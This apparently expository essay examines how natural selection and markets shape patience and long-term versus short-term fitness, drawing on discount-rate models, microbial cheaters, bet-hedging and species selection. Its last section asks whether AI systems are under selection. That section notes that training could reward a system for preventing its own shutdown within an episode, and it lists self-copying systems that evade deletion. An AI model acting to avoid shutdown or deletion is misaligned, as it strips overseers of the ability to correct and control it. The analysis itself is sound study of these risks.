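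Patient agents might also be better fighters, since they can save for weapons and walls before they need them. But a large store attracts raiders, and an impatient agent that can seize it has no need to save. The incentive to seize also grows as patient agents accumulate wealth. A raid on them brings in far more when they own 99% of the wealth than when they own 1%, and by then everyone else has almost nothing to lose by breaking contracts.

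## How patient natural selection makes animals and people

Markets can move wealth towards the most patient traders, but the theorems about these markets don't explain where patience comes from. Biologists and economists have tried to work out how patient natural selection would make an organism. They express the answer as a discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 2% a year, a benefit 35 years away counts about half as much as the same benefit today.

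In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers assumed that human patience has reached an evolutionary equilibrium, where no mutation that changed it would spread. People should then be indifferent between two options that pass on their genes equally well. To find their discount rate, he asked how large a later benefit must be to make up for losing a present one.

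### A daughter counts half

Suppose a mother has some spare grain. She can eat it, which raises her own chance of survival by a small amount a. Or she can plant it, which raises her daughter's chance of survival by b when the daughter reaches the mother's present age. Rogers's argument follows a rare gene that inclines mothers to plant:

1. The mother carries the gene, so planting costs it a, multiplied by the number of further children a woman of her age can expect.
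2. The daughter has half of her mother's genes, so she carries this one with a probability of one half.
3. The daughter will be as old as her mother is now when the benefit arrives, so in a stable population she can expect the same number of further children. That number cancels out.

The gene spreads if b/2 is greater than a and declines if it is smaller. At equilibrium b equals 2a, so a benefit one generation later counts half. Over a generation of T years, this corresponds to a yearly rate of

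ln 2 / T

Rogers takes T as 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and gets 2.4%. He calls this about 2% a year and argues that long-term interest rates should be close to it after inflation. If the population is growing, its growth rate must be added, because one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. Rogers sets population growth at zero because human numbers barely grew for most of prehistory.

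The halving repeats in every generation. A grandchild counts for a quarter, and a descendant ten generations (about 290 years) away counts for 1/1,024. Selection would therefore give people almost no reason to make sacrifices for a single descendant three centuries from now.

But this applies only to a benefit that one descendant alone can use or that all of them must divide. In a stable population, a woman has on average two children, four grandchildren and, if her descendants don't marry one another, 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. A secret remedy that helped each of those 1,024 as much as it would help her would count in full, because 1,024 times 1/1,024 is one. A field they had to split would count only about a thousandth as much.

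Benefits to oneself are not halved, but the number of children a person has still to come falls with age. Using data on births in nineteenth-century Utah and death rates from a standard demographic table, Rogers calculates that a woman of 20 should discount a five-year delay at 5.9% a year and a 20-year delay at 3.2%. For delays of more than 50 years, the rate is about 2% at every age.

### Copying without sex

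The halving disappears if offspring are exact genetic copies. More generally, if a fraction r of an agent's successors carry the variant in question, the discount rate is

−ln r / T + population growth rate

The value of r is one half with sex but one with perfect copying, which makes its logarithm zero and leaves only population growth. The economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart had reached this result in 1990, because they assumed that parents and children are genetically identical. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that selection in their model favours the "golden rule" of saving, the rate that gives every generation the highest consumption it can sustain. No generation counts for less than another, apart from the effect of population growth. People in rich Western countries save much less than this rate.

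Hansson and Stuart also differ from Rogers about which growth rate matters. They used European figures since 1500, which gave a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. As Collins points out, this assumes that patience can evolve within a few centuries. Rogers thinks genetic change is too slow for that, so only the average growth rate over a long prehistory matters.

Hanson based a forecast on this work in 1997, though he credited the halving to Hansson and Stuart. He expected people to get better at exchanging information without sexual reproduction, so that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would prevail. He imagined a future of very patient asexual beings rather than the impatient young men of science fiction.

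The forecast is right about the halving, but the other terms in the formula matter too. If a population of copies doubled every year, a benefit a year away would count half as much as an immediate one, a much steeper discount than Rogers derives for humans. Asexual successors would be very patient only once their growth had slowed. Copying errors also matter more when generations are short. Suppose 1% of copies lose the variant in each generation. With 29-year generations, this adds almost nothing to the yearly discount rate, but with one-day generations, a benefit a year away counts less than 3% as much as an immediate one.

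### Doubts about the 2%

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (2008), a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes accept his approach but reject his figure because mothers differ in age. A mother of 20 must wait 20 years for her newborn daughter to reach her own age, so by Rogers's reasoning she needs a return of about 3.5% a year, while a mother of 40 needs only 1.7%. No single interest rate can leave both indifferent. At 2.4%, the younger mother would save nothing for this purpose and the older one would save as much as she could.

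To show that this matters, Robson and Szentes construct an imaginary species whose members live for at most three years and receive food only at age two. Mothers save for their newborn daughters, but each daughter uses the gift at age one, when she is younger than her mother was when giving it. If the interest rate is below a certain level, no mother makes the kind of gift in Rogers's derivation, so the halving cannot determine the rate.

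Their other main objection is that Rogers values all daughters of the same age equally, although a daughter who receives more from her mother has better prospects than her sisters. In the imaginary species, mothers who used his measure would save too little. Robson and Szentes agree that the one half is important, but the discount rate also depends on how much food improves survival at each age. The match between Rogers's 2% and observed interest rates is therefore weak evidence for his theory.

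### The risk of death

A constant risk of death acts as a discount rate. Suppose an animal can raise one extra offspring this year, or store the food as fat and raise 1.2 extra offspring next year. If 30% of animals die over the winter, waiting produces 0.84 offspring on average, and selection favours breeding now. If only 10% die, waiting produces 1.08, and selection favours waiting. With a constant yearly risk δ, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−δt), which is the weight a discount rate of δ gives to a benefit t years away.

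Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, derive the general rule that in a simple asexual species, the discount rate is the death rate plus the population growth rate. They think many animals fit the rule. For example, predators kill fewer birds than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, and birds devote more resources to maintaining their bodies. Birds may live even longer than their lower risk from predators would imply.

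Rogers found that raising life expectancy from 20 years to 80 hardly changes the discount rates in his model. He explains that in a population of constant size, high mortality goes with high fertility, and their effects nearly cancel out. The model also lets a relative receive the benefit of an investment if the investor has died. The risk of death is therefore a strong reason to discount benefits that end with their owner, such as an animal's body fat, and a weaker reason to discount benefits that heirs can keep, such as a field.

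Robson and colleagues also disagree with Rogers about how sex affects patience. Rogers thought it makes people less patient because the mother in his model gives up something now for a daughter who benefits a generation later. In Robson and colleagues' full model, each parent instead divides its food between its own survival and that of its newborns, and cannot store any for later. Because the newborns carry only half of its genes, selection favours parents that keep more for themselves. Adults then survive better, which can make them more patient.

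The models also differ on age. Rogers predicts that children discount slowly and young adults fastest. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, predict a U-shape, with the highest rates in childhood and old age. Their model includes bodily growth, which Rogers leaves out. A child who eats more today grows faster and can then gather more food, so food now is worth more to the child than the same amount later.

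### How impatient people and animals are

Measured human discount rates are much higher than most of these models predict. Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, says they are typically above 10% a year. At 10%, a benefit 29 years away is worth about 6% of an immediate one, whereas Rogers derives a value of half. Mortality is too low to explain the whole difference. Robson and colleagues cite estimates of hunter-gatherer mortality of about 1% a year at age 10 and 4% at age 60.

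Robson and colleagues suggest that young adults look too impatient because their resources grow with age. Someone who expects to have more food later has a good reason to want some now. Older adults, whose resources are shrinking, have a reason to want some later instead, and they do seem too patient given their high risk of death.

Laboratory animals can be far more impatient. Pigeons and rats often choose a small portion of food over one twice as large that arrives a few seconds later. If a 15-second delay halves the value of food to a pigeon, the risk of death could explain this only if the pigeon had a 50% chance of dying in those 15 seconds.

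One explanation is that the animal follows a foraging rule that works in the wild. Suppose a bird takes whichever food comes at the highest rate, counting only the time until the food arrives. In the wild, it searches for 50 seconds to find a bush and picks two berries in ten seconds, which is one berry every 30 seconds. If another 20 seconds at the same bush would bring one more berry, the bird stays and gets more food in the long run.

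In a laboratory, the same bird might choose between two pellets after five seconds and four pellets after 20, with a pause of a minute after either choice. By the rule, the bird should take the two pellets, since 2/5 is more than 4/20. But with the pause included, it gets two pellets every 65 seconds instead of four every 80, or 38% less food over time. Its choice looks impatient because the experiment separates eating sooner from starting the next search sooner, which go together in the wild.

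Over longer periods, many animals act as if they were patient. Rogers notes that any animal that builds a nest or burrow is putting off a reward. Chu and colleagues describe birds that must decide as yearlings whether to leave and try to breed at once or stay for a year and help their parents. Those that stay face less danger, gain experience and may inherit the nesting site. An animal that is impatient over seconds can therefore be patient over seasons, depending on the choices its ancestors faced.

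Uncertain rewards are another explanation. Food left for later may rot, or a rival may take it. Suppose half of all hiding places are safe, and in the other half food has a 50% chance of disappearing each day. An animal that can't tell them apart should expect to lose 25% of its hidden food on the first day. Food that lasts is probably in a safe place, so the expected loss of what remains falls to about 17% on the second day and 0.1% on the tenth. Chu and colleagues credit Peter Sozou with showing in 1998 that risk can lead selection to favour steep discounting over short delays and much less over long ones.

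Impatience can also protect an agent from threats. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) models farmers who grow wheat and sheriffs who demand a share of it and threaten to punish those who refuse. Suppose a sheriff threatens to destroy 100 bushels next season. A farmer who values next season as much as this one will give up to 100 bushels to prevent it, while a farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 will give up to only 50. The impatient farmer also invests less and harvests less, but if his harvest is smaller by fewer than 50 bushels, he can still end up with more wheat than the patient farmer.

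Under some conditions, the model reaches a stable mix of patient and impatient farmers, while the sheriffs become ever more patient. This counts against the claim that all survivors eventually behave as if they cared about the long run. However, the result requires sheriffs to see how patient each farmer is before they make a demand. A patient farmer who could pass as impatient would hand over less and still invest fully.

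### Have people become more patient?

Rogers assumed that selection on human patience was complete. Stefanski and Trew (2020), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that it is still under way. They start from estimates that global real interest rates fell from around 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today, while the return on English land fell from around 10% in the thirteenth century to between 1% and 2%. This decline does not fit well with Rogers's prediction of a nearly constant rate of about 2%. In standard theory, interest rates are high when people are impatient or expect to be much richer later. Incomes barely grew before 1800 and grew faster afterwards, which should have pushed rates up. Stefanski and Trew therefore conclude that people must have become more patient.

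Selection could have caused this if people differ in patience, children resemble their parents in it, and patient people have more children. Stefanski and Trew cite experiments and surveys for the first condition, and studies of families in Denmark and Bangladesh for the second. For the third, they use a German survey in which around 30,000 people rated their own patience from 0 to 10. Those who gave higher ratings had more children, even after adjusting for age, income and other differences.

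Stefanski and Trew's model divides the world's population into 2,000 dynasties, each with its own discount factor, which children inherit exactly. Children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them. Land is fixed in supply, and patient dynasties gradually buy it from impatient ones. Stefanski and Trew set the mix of dynasties to match patience data from around 2000 and calculate backwards to 1300. They find that the model explains most of the fall in interest rates. It also fits English wills from 1585 to 1638, in which richer fathers left more surviving children, although it predicts about one child too many for the very rich.

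Each part of this evidence has other explanations. Having children might make people more patient, or more inclined to call themselves patient. The economic historian Gregory Clark explains the pattern in the wills by income alone, since richer families could support more children whatever their patience. The model also reproduces only roughly half the fall in interest rates in the historical series. Its formula gives a rate of about 11% in 1300 and 6.3% in 2000, a fall of about 5 percentage points. The 2000 rate is 6.3% because Stefanski and Trew match it to the return on shares.

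Selection in the model is also extremely strong. A dynasty with a yearly discount factor of 0.94 multiplies more than twice as fast in each generation as one with a factor of 0.91. According to the model's formulas, about half of the people alive in 2000 descend from only a few hundred of the 370 million people alive in 1300. Real families marry one another, and children only partly resemble their parents, so real selection would be much slower. Stefanski and Trew do test sudden changes in a few people's patience. Those who become less patient soon dwindle, while a small group with the greatest patience the model allows would take over in less than a thousand years instead of several thousand.

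Some selection for patience may still have taken place. Stefanski and Trew cite work by Oded Galor and Ömer Özak, who found that people today have a longer-term outlook in regions where crop yields were historically higher. Their explanation is that people who could wait gained more from farming there and had more surviving children. Parents could have passed on this outlook through upbringing as well as genes.

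But the patience that Stefanski and Trew describe is modest. Even the dynasty that eventually takes over their model has a yearly discount factor of only about 0.98, so it gives a benefit 100 years away about 11% of the weight it would give the same benefit today, and one 1,000 years away about two parts in ten billion. A mathematical condition in the model sets this limit, so selection could go further if more patient people appeared and kept having more children than the rest.

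## What happens in nature when short-term and long-term fitness conflict

The models of discounting assume that selection has had time to produce a stable response to delay. Biologists have also studied cases where one variant multiplies faster now but another would do better over a longer span. In some cases the faster variant won and then destroyed itself, and in others a slower variant overtook it. Much of the evidence comes from microbes, because researchers can follow hundreds of their generations in a few months. None of the organisms plans ahead, so the cases show how selection acts on inherited traits, and applying them to agents with foresight takes further argument.

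### Microbes that evolve into a dead end

Levin and Bull (1994) proposed in *Short-sighted evolution and the virulence of pathogenic microorganisms* that some diseases are by-products of evolution inside a single patient. A microbe may go through many generations in one infected person, continually producing new mutants. A mutant that escapes the immune system, or grows in a tissue where it has no competitors, becomes more common inside that person, even if the mutation makes it less likely to spread to anyone else.

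Bacterial meningitis may be an example. Levin (1996), in *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites*, explains that the bacteria that cause it normally live in the nose and throat and spread in droplets. The fluid around the brain and spinal cord contains no competitors and has only modest defences, so a strain that can grow there has a local advantage. The resulting inflammation can kill the patient, but the bacteria in the fluid cannot spread to another person. Similarly, poliovirus normally grows in the lining of the mouth, throat and intestines and reaches new hosts through faeces. It does its serious damage in the central nervous system, but the virus particles that invade it almost certainly infect nobody else.

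Most people who carry these microbes never develop the severe disease, and the microbes in their throats and intestines go on to infect others. If Levin and Bull are right, the invasive variants arise anew in each patient and outcompete the other variants there, but never build up in the species as a whole.

Levin calls the evidence for both examples mostly circumstantial. Microbes can also harm people by coincidence. The soil bacterium that causes botulism, for example, makes a toxin that kills people who eat badly canned food, and it is hard to see how those deaths could have helped the toxin evolve. To test whether the bacteria in a meningitis patient's spinal fluid evolved there, Levin suggests comparing them with the strain that first infected the patient. If they did, they should differ genetically from that strain and outgrow it in the fluid, but they should not be unusually common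 in the places from which the infection spreads.

HIV differs because almost everyone with an untreated infection eventually becomes ill. When Levin wrote, an infection in an industrialised country lasted eight to ten years on average. Early in an epidemic, most transmission happens soon after infection, when virus levels in the blood first peak. Several theories hold that the virus then keeps evolving inside the patient until the immune system fails. A strain that causes AIDS after nine years may by then have infected most of the people it ever will, so the late damage hardly reduces its spread. Lythgoe, Pellis and Fraser (2013), in *IS HIV SHORT-SIGHTED?*, modelled strains that compete within patients and also spread between them. They found that how virulence evolves across the epidemic depends on how mutations inside the patient lead from one strain to fitter ones.

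Evolution inside a host can make a microbe less dangerous. In *Within-host evolution decreases virulence in an opportunistic bacterial pathogen*, Mikonranta, Mappes and colleagues (2015) let the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* infect one fruit fly after another and compared it with strains that had evolved only outside flies. The bacteria that evolved inside flies became less virulent.

Cancer follows the same pattern as meningitis, but with the body's own cells instead of bacteria. A cell that ignores signals to stop dividing leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours, and the tumour grows even though it will die with the patient. A few cancers spread between animals, including one in dogs that has outlived its first host by thousands of years, but most cannot. Selection between animals works against cancer, because animals whose cells restrain one another live longer and leave more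 young.

A tumour might destroy itself before it kills the patient. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a tumour in which some cells break down sugar quickly but wastefully and release lactic acid. In one run, these cells reach about 10% of the population, and the acid then kills cells faster than the population can replace them. The result depends on the chosen parameter values, so it shows that such a collapse is possible but not that it happens in real tumours.

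### Cheats that destroy their own population

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives famine by cooperating. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into tough spores and the rest die or stay as they are. A "cheater" is a strain that makes few spores by itself but more than its share in a mixed group. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* describes a cheater that started as 1% of the cells and produced about 25% of the viable spores. Its ratio to the rest of the population rose from 1:99 to about 1:3, a 33-fold increase in a single famine.

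Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheaters with a cooperative strain and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and germination. Some cheaters persisted, while others spread and drove themselves extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that cheaters of the same species have repeatedly multiplied fast in the laboratory, sometimes causing population crashes and extinctions.

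In a simple model, a variant can gain share in every round and still die out. Suppose a flask has room for a million cells, and a population of only cooperators would double between famines if it had space. A mixed population multiplies by twice the fraction of cooperators, because only they make the group's spores possible. Cheaters start at 1% of the cells, and the ratio of cheaters to cooperators triples each round. The flask stays full for five rounds. By the start of the sixth, cheaters make up 71% of the cells, and the population begins to shrink. It falls to about 140,000 after seven rounds, 360 after nine and four after ten, and the eleventh famine kills the last cells.

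The replicator equation predicts the cheaters' share correctly throughout, because it tracks shares, not total numbers. Cheating is always the fitter strategy over the next round, but over 11 rounds both types have a fitness of zero.

*Putting theory to the test* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, 2024) reports a collapse of this kind in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The researchers grew it on gelatin, which the cells can use only after their secreted enzymes break it down. The cooperative strain makes these enzymes. A mutant saves energy by not making them but still eats the digested protein. Fresh medium flowed through a 100-millilitre vessel at 12 millilitres an hour and carried cells out, so the population had to double about every six hours to avoid shrinking. Two populations containing only cooperators stayed dense. When the researchers added the mutant, the populations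 collapsed during runs of about eight days.

The mutants' share changed quite differently across the four mixed populations. Lynn and colleagues attribute this to further mutations that made some cheaters fitter, and their experiments supported this. They also note that few earlier studies had shown a whole population collapsing. In an ordinary flask or on a plate, cells accumulate until the food is gone, so cheaters can stop growth without removing existing cells.

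Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that undermines its own persistence. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life-history intraguild predation systems* notes that it appears in many ecological models but has received little attention from researchers who study real populations. The laboratory cases show that it can happen, but not how often it does in nature.

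### Bacteria that started behind and won

The opposite happened in a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Researchers follow 12 populations descended from a single strain and freeze samples along the way. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population. They already knew from later samples which mutations would take over by generation 1,500, so they could pick two "eventual winners", which carried two of those mutations, and two "eventual losers", which did not.

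All four were between 13% and 23% fitter than the original ancestor. But the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, and would have died out in about another 350 generations if the gap had stayed the same. They might have won by luck, by acquiring a very good mutation just in time, or they might have had better prospects from the start.

To find out, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original population. The first successful mutations raised the eventual winners' fitness by 1.8 percentage points more than the eventual losers', which still left the winners about 4.5% behind. By the end, after several mutations, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers' descendants. This advantage was probabilistic,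 since not every descendant of a winner beat every descendant of a loser.

Part of the reason was a gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly the cell coils its DNA. Both groups had a helpful mutation in this gene, at neighbouring positions in the resulting protein. A later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, was highly beneficial alongside the winners' version of *topA* but almost useless alongside the losers'. Woods and colleagues sequenced *spoT* in the 40 evolved bacteria and found new mutations in six of the 20 descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. They found no sign that the winners mutated faster.

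*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* cautions that Woods and colleagues did not measure long-term fitness directly. They measured fitness over one day, or about seven generations, at the start and again at the end, but did not put the two groups together and count the descendants of each after 883 generations. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, since the same reversal appeared on average across the replays.

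In the original population, selection worked against the eventual winners until their later mutations arrived. With slightly worse luck, the fitter group would have driven them out before those mutations arrived.

### Selection between species

Over millions of years, selection can act on whole species as it acts on individual bacteria in a flask. Many flowering plants have both male and female organs, and some can reject their own pollen, a trait called self-incompatibility. Plants often lose this trait, and the short-term gain can be large. In a stable population, a plant that only crosses with others passes on about two sets of genes, one through its seeds and one through its pollen. A plant that fertilises all its own seeds and also pollinates its neighbours passes on three. It can also set seed without a partner, although inbred seedlings may be weaker.

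In *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010), Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues asked why the ability of some plants to reject their own pollen has not disappeared. They studied the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes, and estimated how quickly species with and without this trait split into new species and die out. Self-fertilising lineages arise often, but so many go extinct that species that reject their own pollen multiply faster overall. The researchers inferred these extinctions from a statistical reconstruction rather than observing them, and some other trait that tends to accompany self-fertilisation could be partly responsible for them.

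With invented rates, the balance is easy to calculate. Suppose that outcrossing species multiply at a rate of 0.10 per million years, that they turn into self-fertilising species at a rate of 0.05, and that self-fertilising species die out faster than they split, for a net rate of −0.05. If lost self-incompatibility never returns, the long-run number of self-fertilising species for each outcrossing one is

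0.05 / (0.10 − 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5

Self-fertilising species therefore settle at a third of the total. Each of their lineages is likely to die out, but new ones keep replacing them. The long-term advantage keeps the short-term trait from taking over but never eliminates it. If survivors in a long competition were like these plants, some would always be short-sighted. That would contradict claim (b), that all survivors end up behaving as if they cared about long-run power.

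Outcrossers are also less secure than their higher rate suggests, because they lose species to conversion and so their numbers grow at only 0.05. If self-fertilising species had a net rate of 0.06, still well below the outcrossers' original 0.10, their share would approach 100%. Outcrossers keep a lasting share only if their advantage in selection between lineages is greater than the rate at which selection within lineages converts them to self-fertilisation.

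*Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals and asexual reproduction in animals as other traits that may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out.

Barnett and Rainey (2025) reproduced selection between lineages in the laboratory by making populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly between two ecological states. Lineages that failed to evolve the required state died out, and successful ones replaced them. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how one lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene that made mutations there very common, so its descendants could switch quickly in either direction. The sequence made later adaptation easier, but it spread because earlier members of the lineage had already needed to make the same switch.

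### Good years and bad years

Changing conditions can also set short-term success against long-term success. Suppose type A multiplies by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, while type B multiplies by 1.5 and 0.8. Good and bad years are equally common. A has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.15, but population growth multiplies from year to year, so the relevant average is the geometric mean. For two equally common outcomes, this is the square root of their product:

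A: √(3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77

B: √(1.5 × 0.8) ≈ 1.10

Type A shrinks by about 23% a year in the long run, while type B grows by about 10%. After ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, 1,000 individuals of type A become about six, and 1,000 of type B become about 6,200.

A's average of 1.6 does correctly describe average growth across many separate populations. If each started with 1,000 individuals of type A, their average size after 20 years would be about 12 million, but a few populations with long runs of good years would account for nearly all of this. Only one in four would be larger after 20 years than at the start. After 100 years, only about 3% would be, compared with 99.8% of type B populations.

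*Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a bet-hedger as a strategy that selection favours, despite its lower average fitness, because its fitness varies less than its rival's. Type B fits this definition. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, biologists first proposed the idea to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't sprout in a given year. The paper traces the idea to Dan Cohen and connects it with John Kelly's work on gambling. The same mathematics explains why the gambler in an earlier section did best by staking a fifth of her wealth.

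Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Each seed that sprouts leaves ten new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while 90% of the seeds that stay in the ground survive either way. If every seed sprouts, the population multiplies by five on average, but it dies out in the first bad year. Long-run growth is fastest when about 45% of the seeds sprout. The population then multiplies by about 5 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. The average falls to 2.75, but the population survives bad years and grows about 57% a year in the long run.

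The result depends on bad luck striking everyone at once. If each individual's luck were independent, about half of a large type A population would do well every year, so A would multiply steadily by 1.6 a year and outgrow B. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated evolving populations and found that a readiness to gamble evolves when individuals' fortunes are less closely linked.

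The long-run winner also depends on how often bad years occur. A good year doubles A's numbers relative to B's, and a bad year cuts them to a quarter, so A wins in the long run if more than two years in three are good. Even if good and bad years are equally likely, three years in a row have a one-in-eight chance of all being good, and that would raise A from 1% of a mixed population to about 7.5%. An observer who saw only those years would conclude that A was the fitter type.

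### What decides which side wins

Myxoma virus shows that selection can act against a trait when the harm to fitness comes early. The virus was extremely deadly when people first released it to control European rabbits in Australia and Europe. Within a fairly short time, researchers were recovering milder viruses from wild rabbits, though these were not nearly as mild as the virus could become in the laboratory. Levin explains that the deadliest strains killed rabbits before many mosquitoes or fleas could pick them up. The mildest strains caused fewer skin lesions and had less virus in the blood, so biting insects probably picked them up less often.

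Epidemiologists summarise this balance with the number of new infections that one infection causes when every host is susceptible:

R₀ = βN / (α + b + ν)

The numerator is the rate of new infections, which depends on how easily the microbe spreads, β, and on the number of susceptible hosts, N. The denominator is the rate at which infections end because the host dies of the disease (α), dies of something else (b) or recovers (ν). The invented strains below show how the answer can also change during an epidemic.

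| | Deadly | Intermediate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections per day, per infected rabbit | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rate at which infections end, per day | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| R₀ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Growth rate per day at the start | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Growth rate once only a third of rabbits are susceptible | −0.15 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The deadly strain spreads fastest at first, and the intermediate strain is the only one still growing later. Levin makes the same point about epidemics in general. Selection favours fast transmission while susceptible hosts are plentiful, and it also favours virulence if the two go together. Once susceptible hosts are scarce, it favours strains that keep their hosts alive longer. In the rabbits, virulence limits the virus's spread within one infection, whereas in HIV it does so years later, after most of the early transmission.

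A variant gains nothing from restraint if the harm from its excess falls only on others. Levin notes that microbes often become more virulent when experimenters transfer them from one host to the next. The transfer removes part of the usual disadvantage of killing a host, because the microbe no longer needs its host to stay alive and meet other hosts. The reverse happened in an experiment with a virus that infects *E. coli* and can pass to the daughter cells when the bacterium divides. The more the virus depended on this route, the less harmful it became, because by this route it multiplied only when its host did.

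Cheaters spread in a mixed group because much of the harm they do falls on cooperators, as it did on the prudent lions in an earlier section. If a group grows from one cell or from close relatives, cheaters are mostly among other cheaters and soon fail. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* describes another limit on cheaters. These amoebae form a stalk that lifts their spores off the ground. Groups that contain cheaters build shorter stalks, which probably work less well, so the cheaters' own spores suffer even in a mixed group.

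The outcome also depends on whether rivals remain to take over after cheaters destroy a population. In a single flask, none do. With many flasks, cooperators from an untouched flask can refill the empty one, much as outcrossing nightshades keep producing new species while self-fertilising ones die out. This works only if cheaters don't spread too far before their own flask dies. They disappear if each doomed flask infects fewer than one other flask on average. For example, if cheaters last ten rounds in a flask and have a 5% chance of reaching a new flask each round, each flask infects 0.5 new flasks on average. If the chance is 20%, each infects two, and the cheaters spread until few cooperative flasks remain.

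**A large population** gave the eventual winners in the *E. coli* experiment the time they needed. If two groups start out equal in number and one doubles 6.3% less often, the ratio of the slower group to the faster one halves about every 16 generations. In a population of four million, the slower group is down to about one cell after 22 halvings, or 350 generations. In a population of 1,000, this takes only ten halvings, or 160 generations. A small population also produces fewer of the mutations that might rescue the slower group. Woods and colleagues expect similar reversals when a population is large enough for competing lineages to acquire several helpful mutations before any one lineage takes over.

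Chance can also defeat a bet-hedger. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* cites a finding by Weissman and colleagues that, in populations of around 100, the type with the higher geometric-mean fitness can be less likely to take over than its rival when the two means differ by only about 0.01. So a long-term advantage may need both a large population and a large enough difference in fitness to outweigh chance.

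### What foresight would add

A cheating bacterium has lost the ability to make spores, so it cannot go back to making them when cheaters become too common. An agent that understood its situation could cheat while cheating was safe and cooperate afterwards. In the earlier flask model, the population would stay full if every cheater began cooperating once their share reached 20%. But each cheater would do better by letting the others cooperate while it kept cheating, so, like the lions, they would need an enforceable agreement.

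In the bet-hedging example, foresight could pay without any agreement. An agent that always knew what kind of year was coming could behave like type A in good years and like type B in bad ones. It would multiply by 3 and 0.8, which is about 55% growth a year in the long run, compared with 10% for B. If its forecasts were right only with probability q for both kinds of year, its advantage over B in logarithmic growth would be

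½ × (q ln 8 − ln 4)

This is positive only if q is above two-thirds, so acting on forecasts that are right 60% of the time would do harm, as with the investments in an earlier section.

The *E. coli* case would demand much more of an agent. An agent in the eventual losers' position would have had to give up a 6.3% advantage because of how one change in a protein would affect the value of another mutation that had not yet happened. Woods and colleagues learned this by running evolution 40 times and sequencing the results. A planner that could learn such things in advance would have a large advantage over any bacterium, but an agent that cared about the distant future without knowing them would have had no reason to choose differently.

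## Whether AI systems are under this kind of selection

Unlike bacteria, some AI systems can already plan ahead, so they could act on long-run aims if selection favoured those aims. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because firms, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing systems, and reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch. Some systems spread faster than others because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them.

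Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares this with the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost users because many websites no longer worked properly in it. Microsoft issued its last version in 2022 and moved to Edge, which is based on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's technology therefore spread through a competitor's product, and a design that spreads this way can outlast the product or firm that introduced it.

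Almost anything that people design, copy and sell would meet Lewontin's conditions. Which traits spread depends on how people or machines choose what to copy, and over what span they measure success. For AI systems, at least four processes make such choices:

| Process | What varies | What decides which variants spread | Span over which success counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A system's possible responses | A score that developers define | One answer or one task |
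| Choice by developers | Trained models, designs and data | Test results and expected sales | Weeks or months between versions |
| Choice by customers | Products on sale | Usefulness, price and reputation | A subscription or contract |
| Self-copying | Copies that run without supervision | Access to computers and escape from deletion | Until the next copy or deletion |

### Success within an episode

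Training adjusts a system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it scores better on examples or tasks. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler stresses how much this differs from evolution. An organism that dies young contributes nothing to later generations, whereas the training algorithm uses a network's failed attempts to determine which way to adjust the parameters. Training also doesn't score a model on its own persistence.

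Even so, one common form of training can follow the same mathematics as selection. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out responses, and those that earn more reward become more likely. Suppose it keeps a number h_i for each possible response i, and chooses that response with a probability p_i proportional to e^(h_i). If each h_i rises at a rate equal to the response's reward, r_i, minus the average reward, then

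dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r_average)

This is the replicator equation with rewards in place of growth rates. But only the system's ways of responding compete, and the system itself does not reproduce or die.

The reward usually covers one episode, a single attempt at a task from start to finish. Later effects don't change it, so a system earns nothing by storing up computing power for next month. Training can still favour survival within the episode. A system with 12 hours to write a piece of software will fail if somebody switches it off after one hour. If it could sometimes prevent this during training, training would reward it for doing so.

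### Why competition might favour selfish systems

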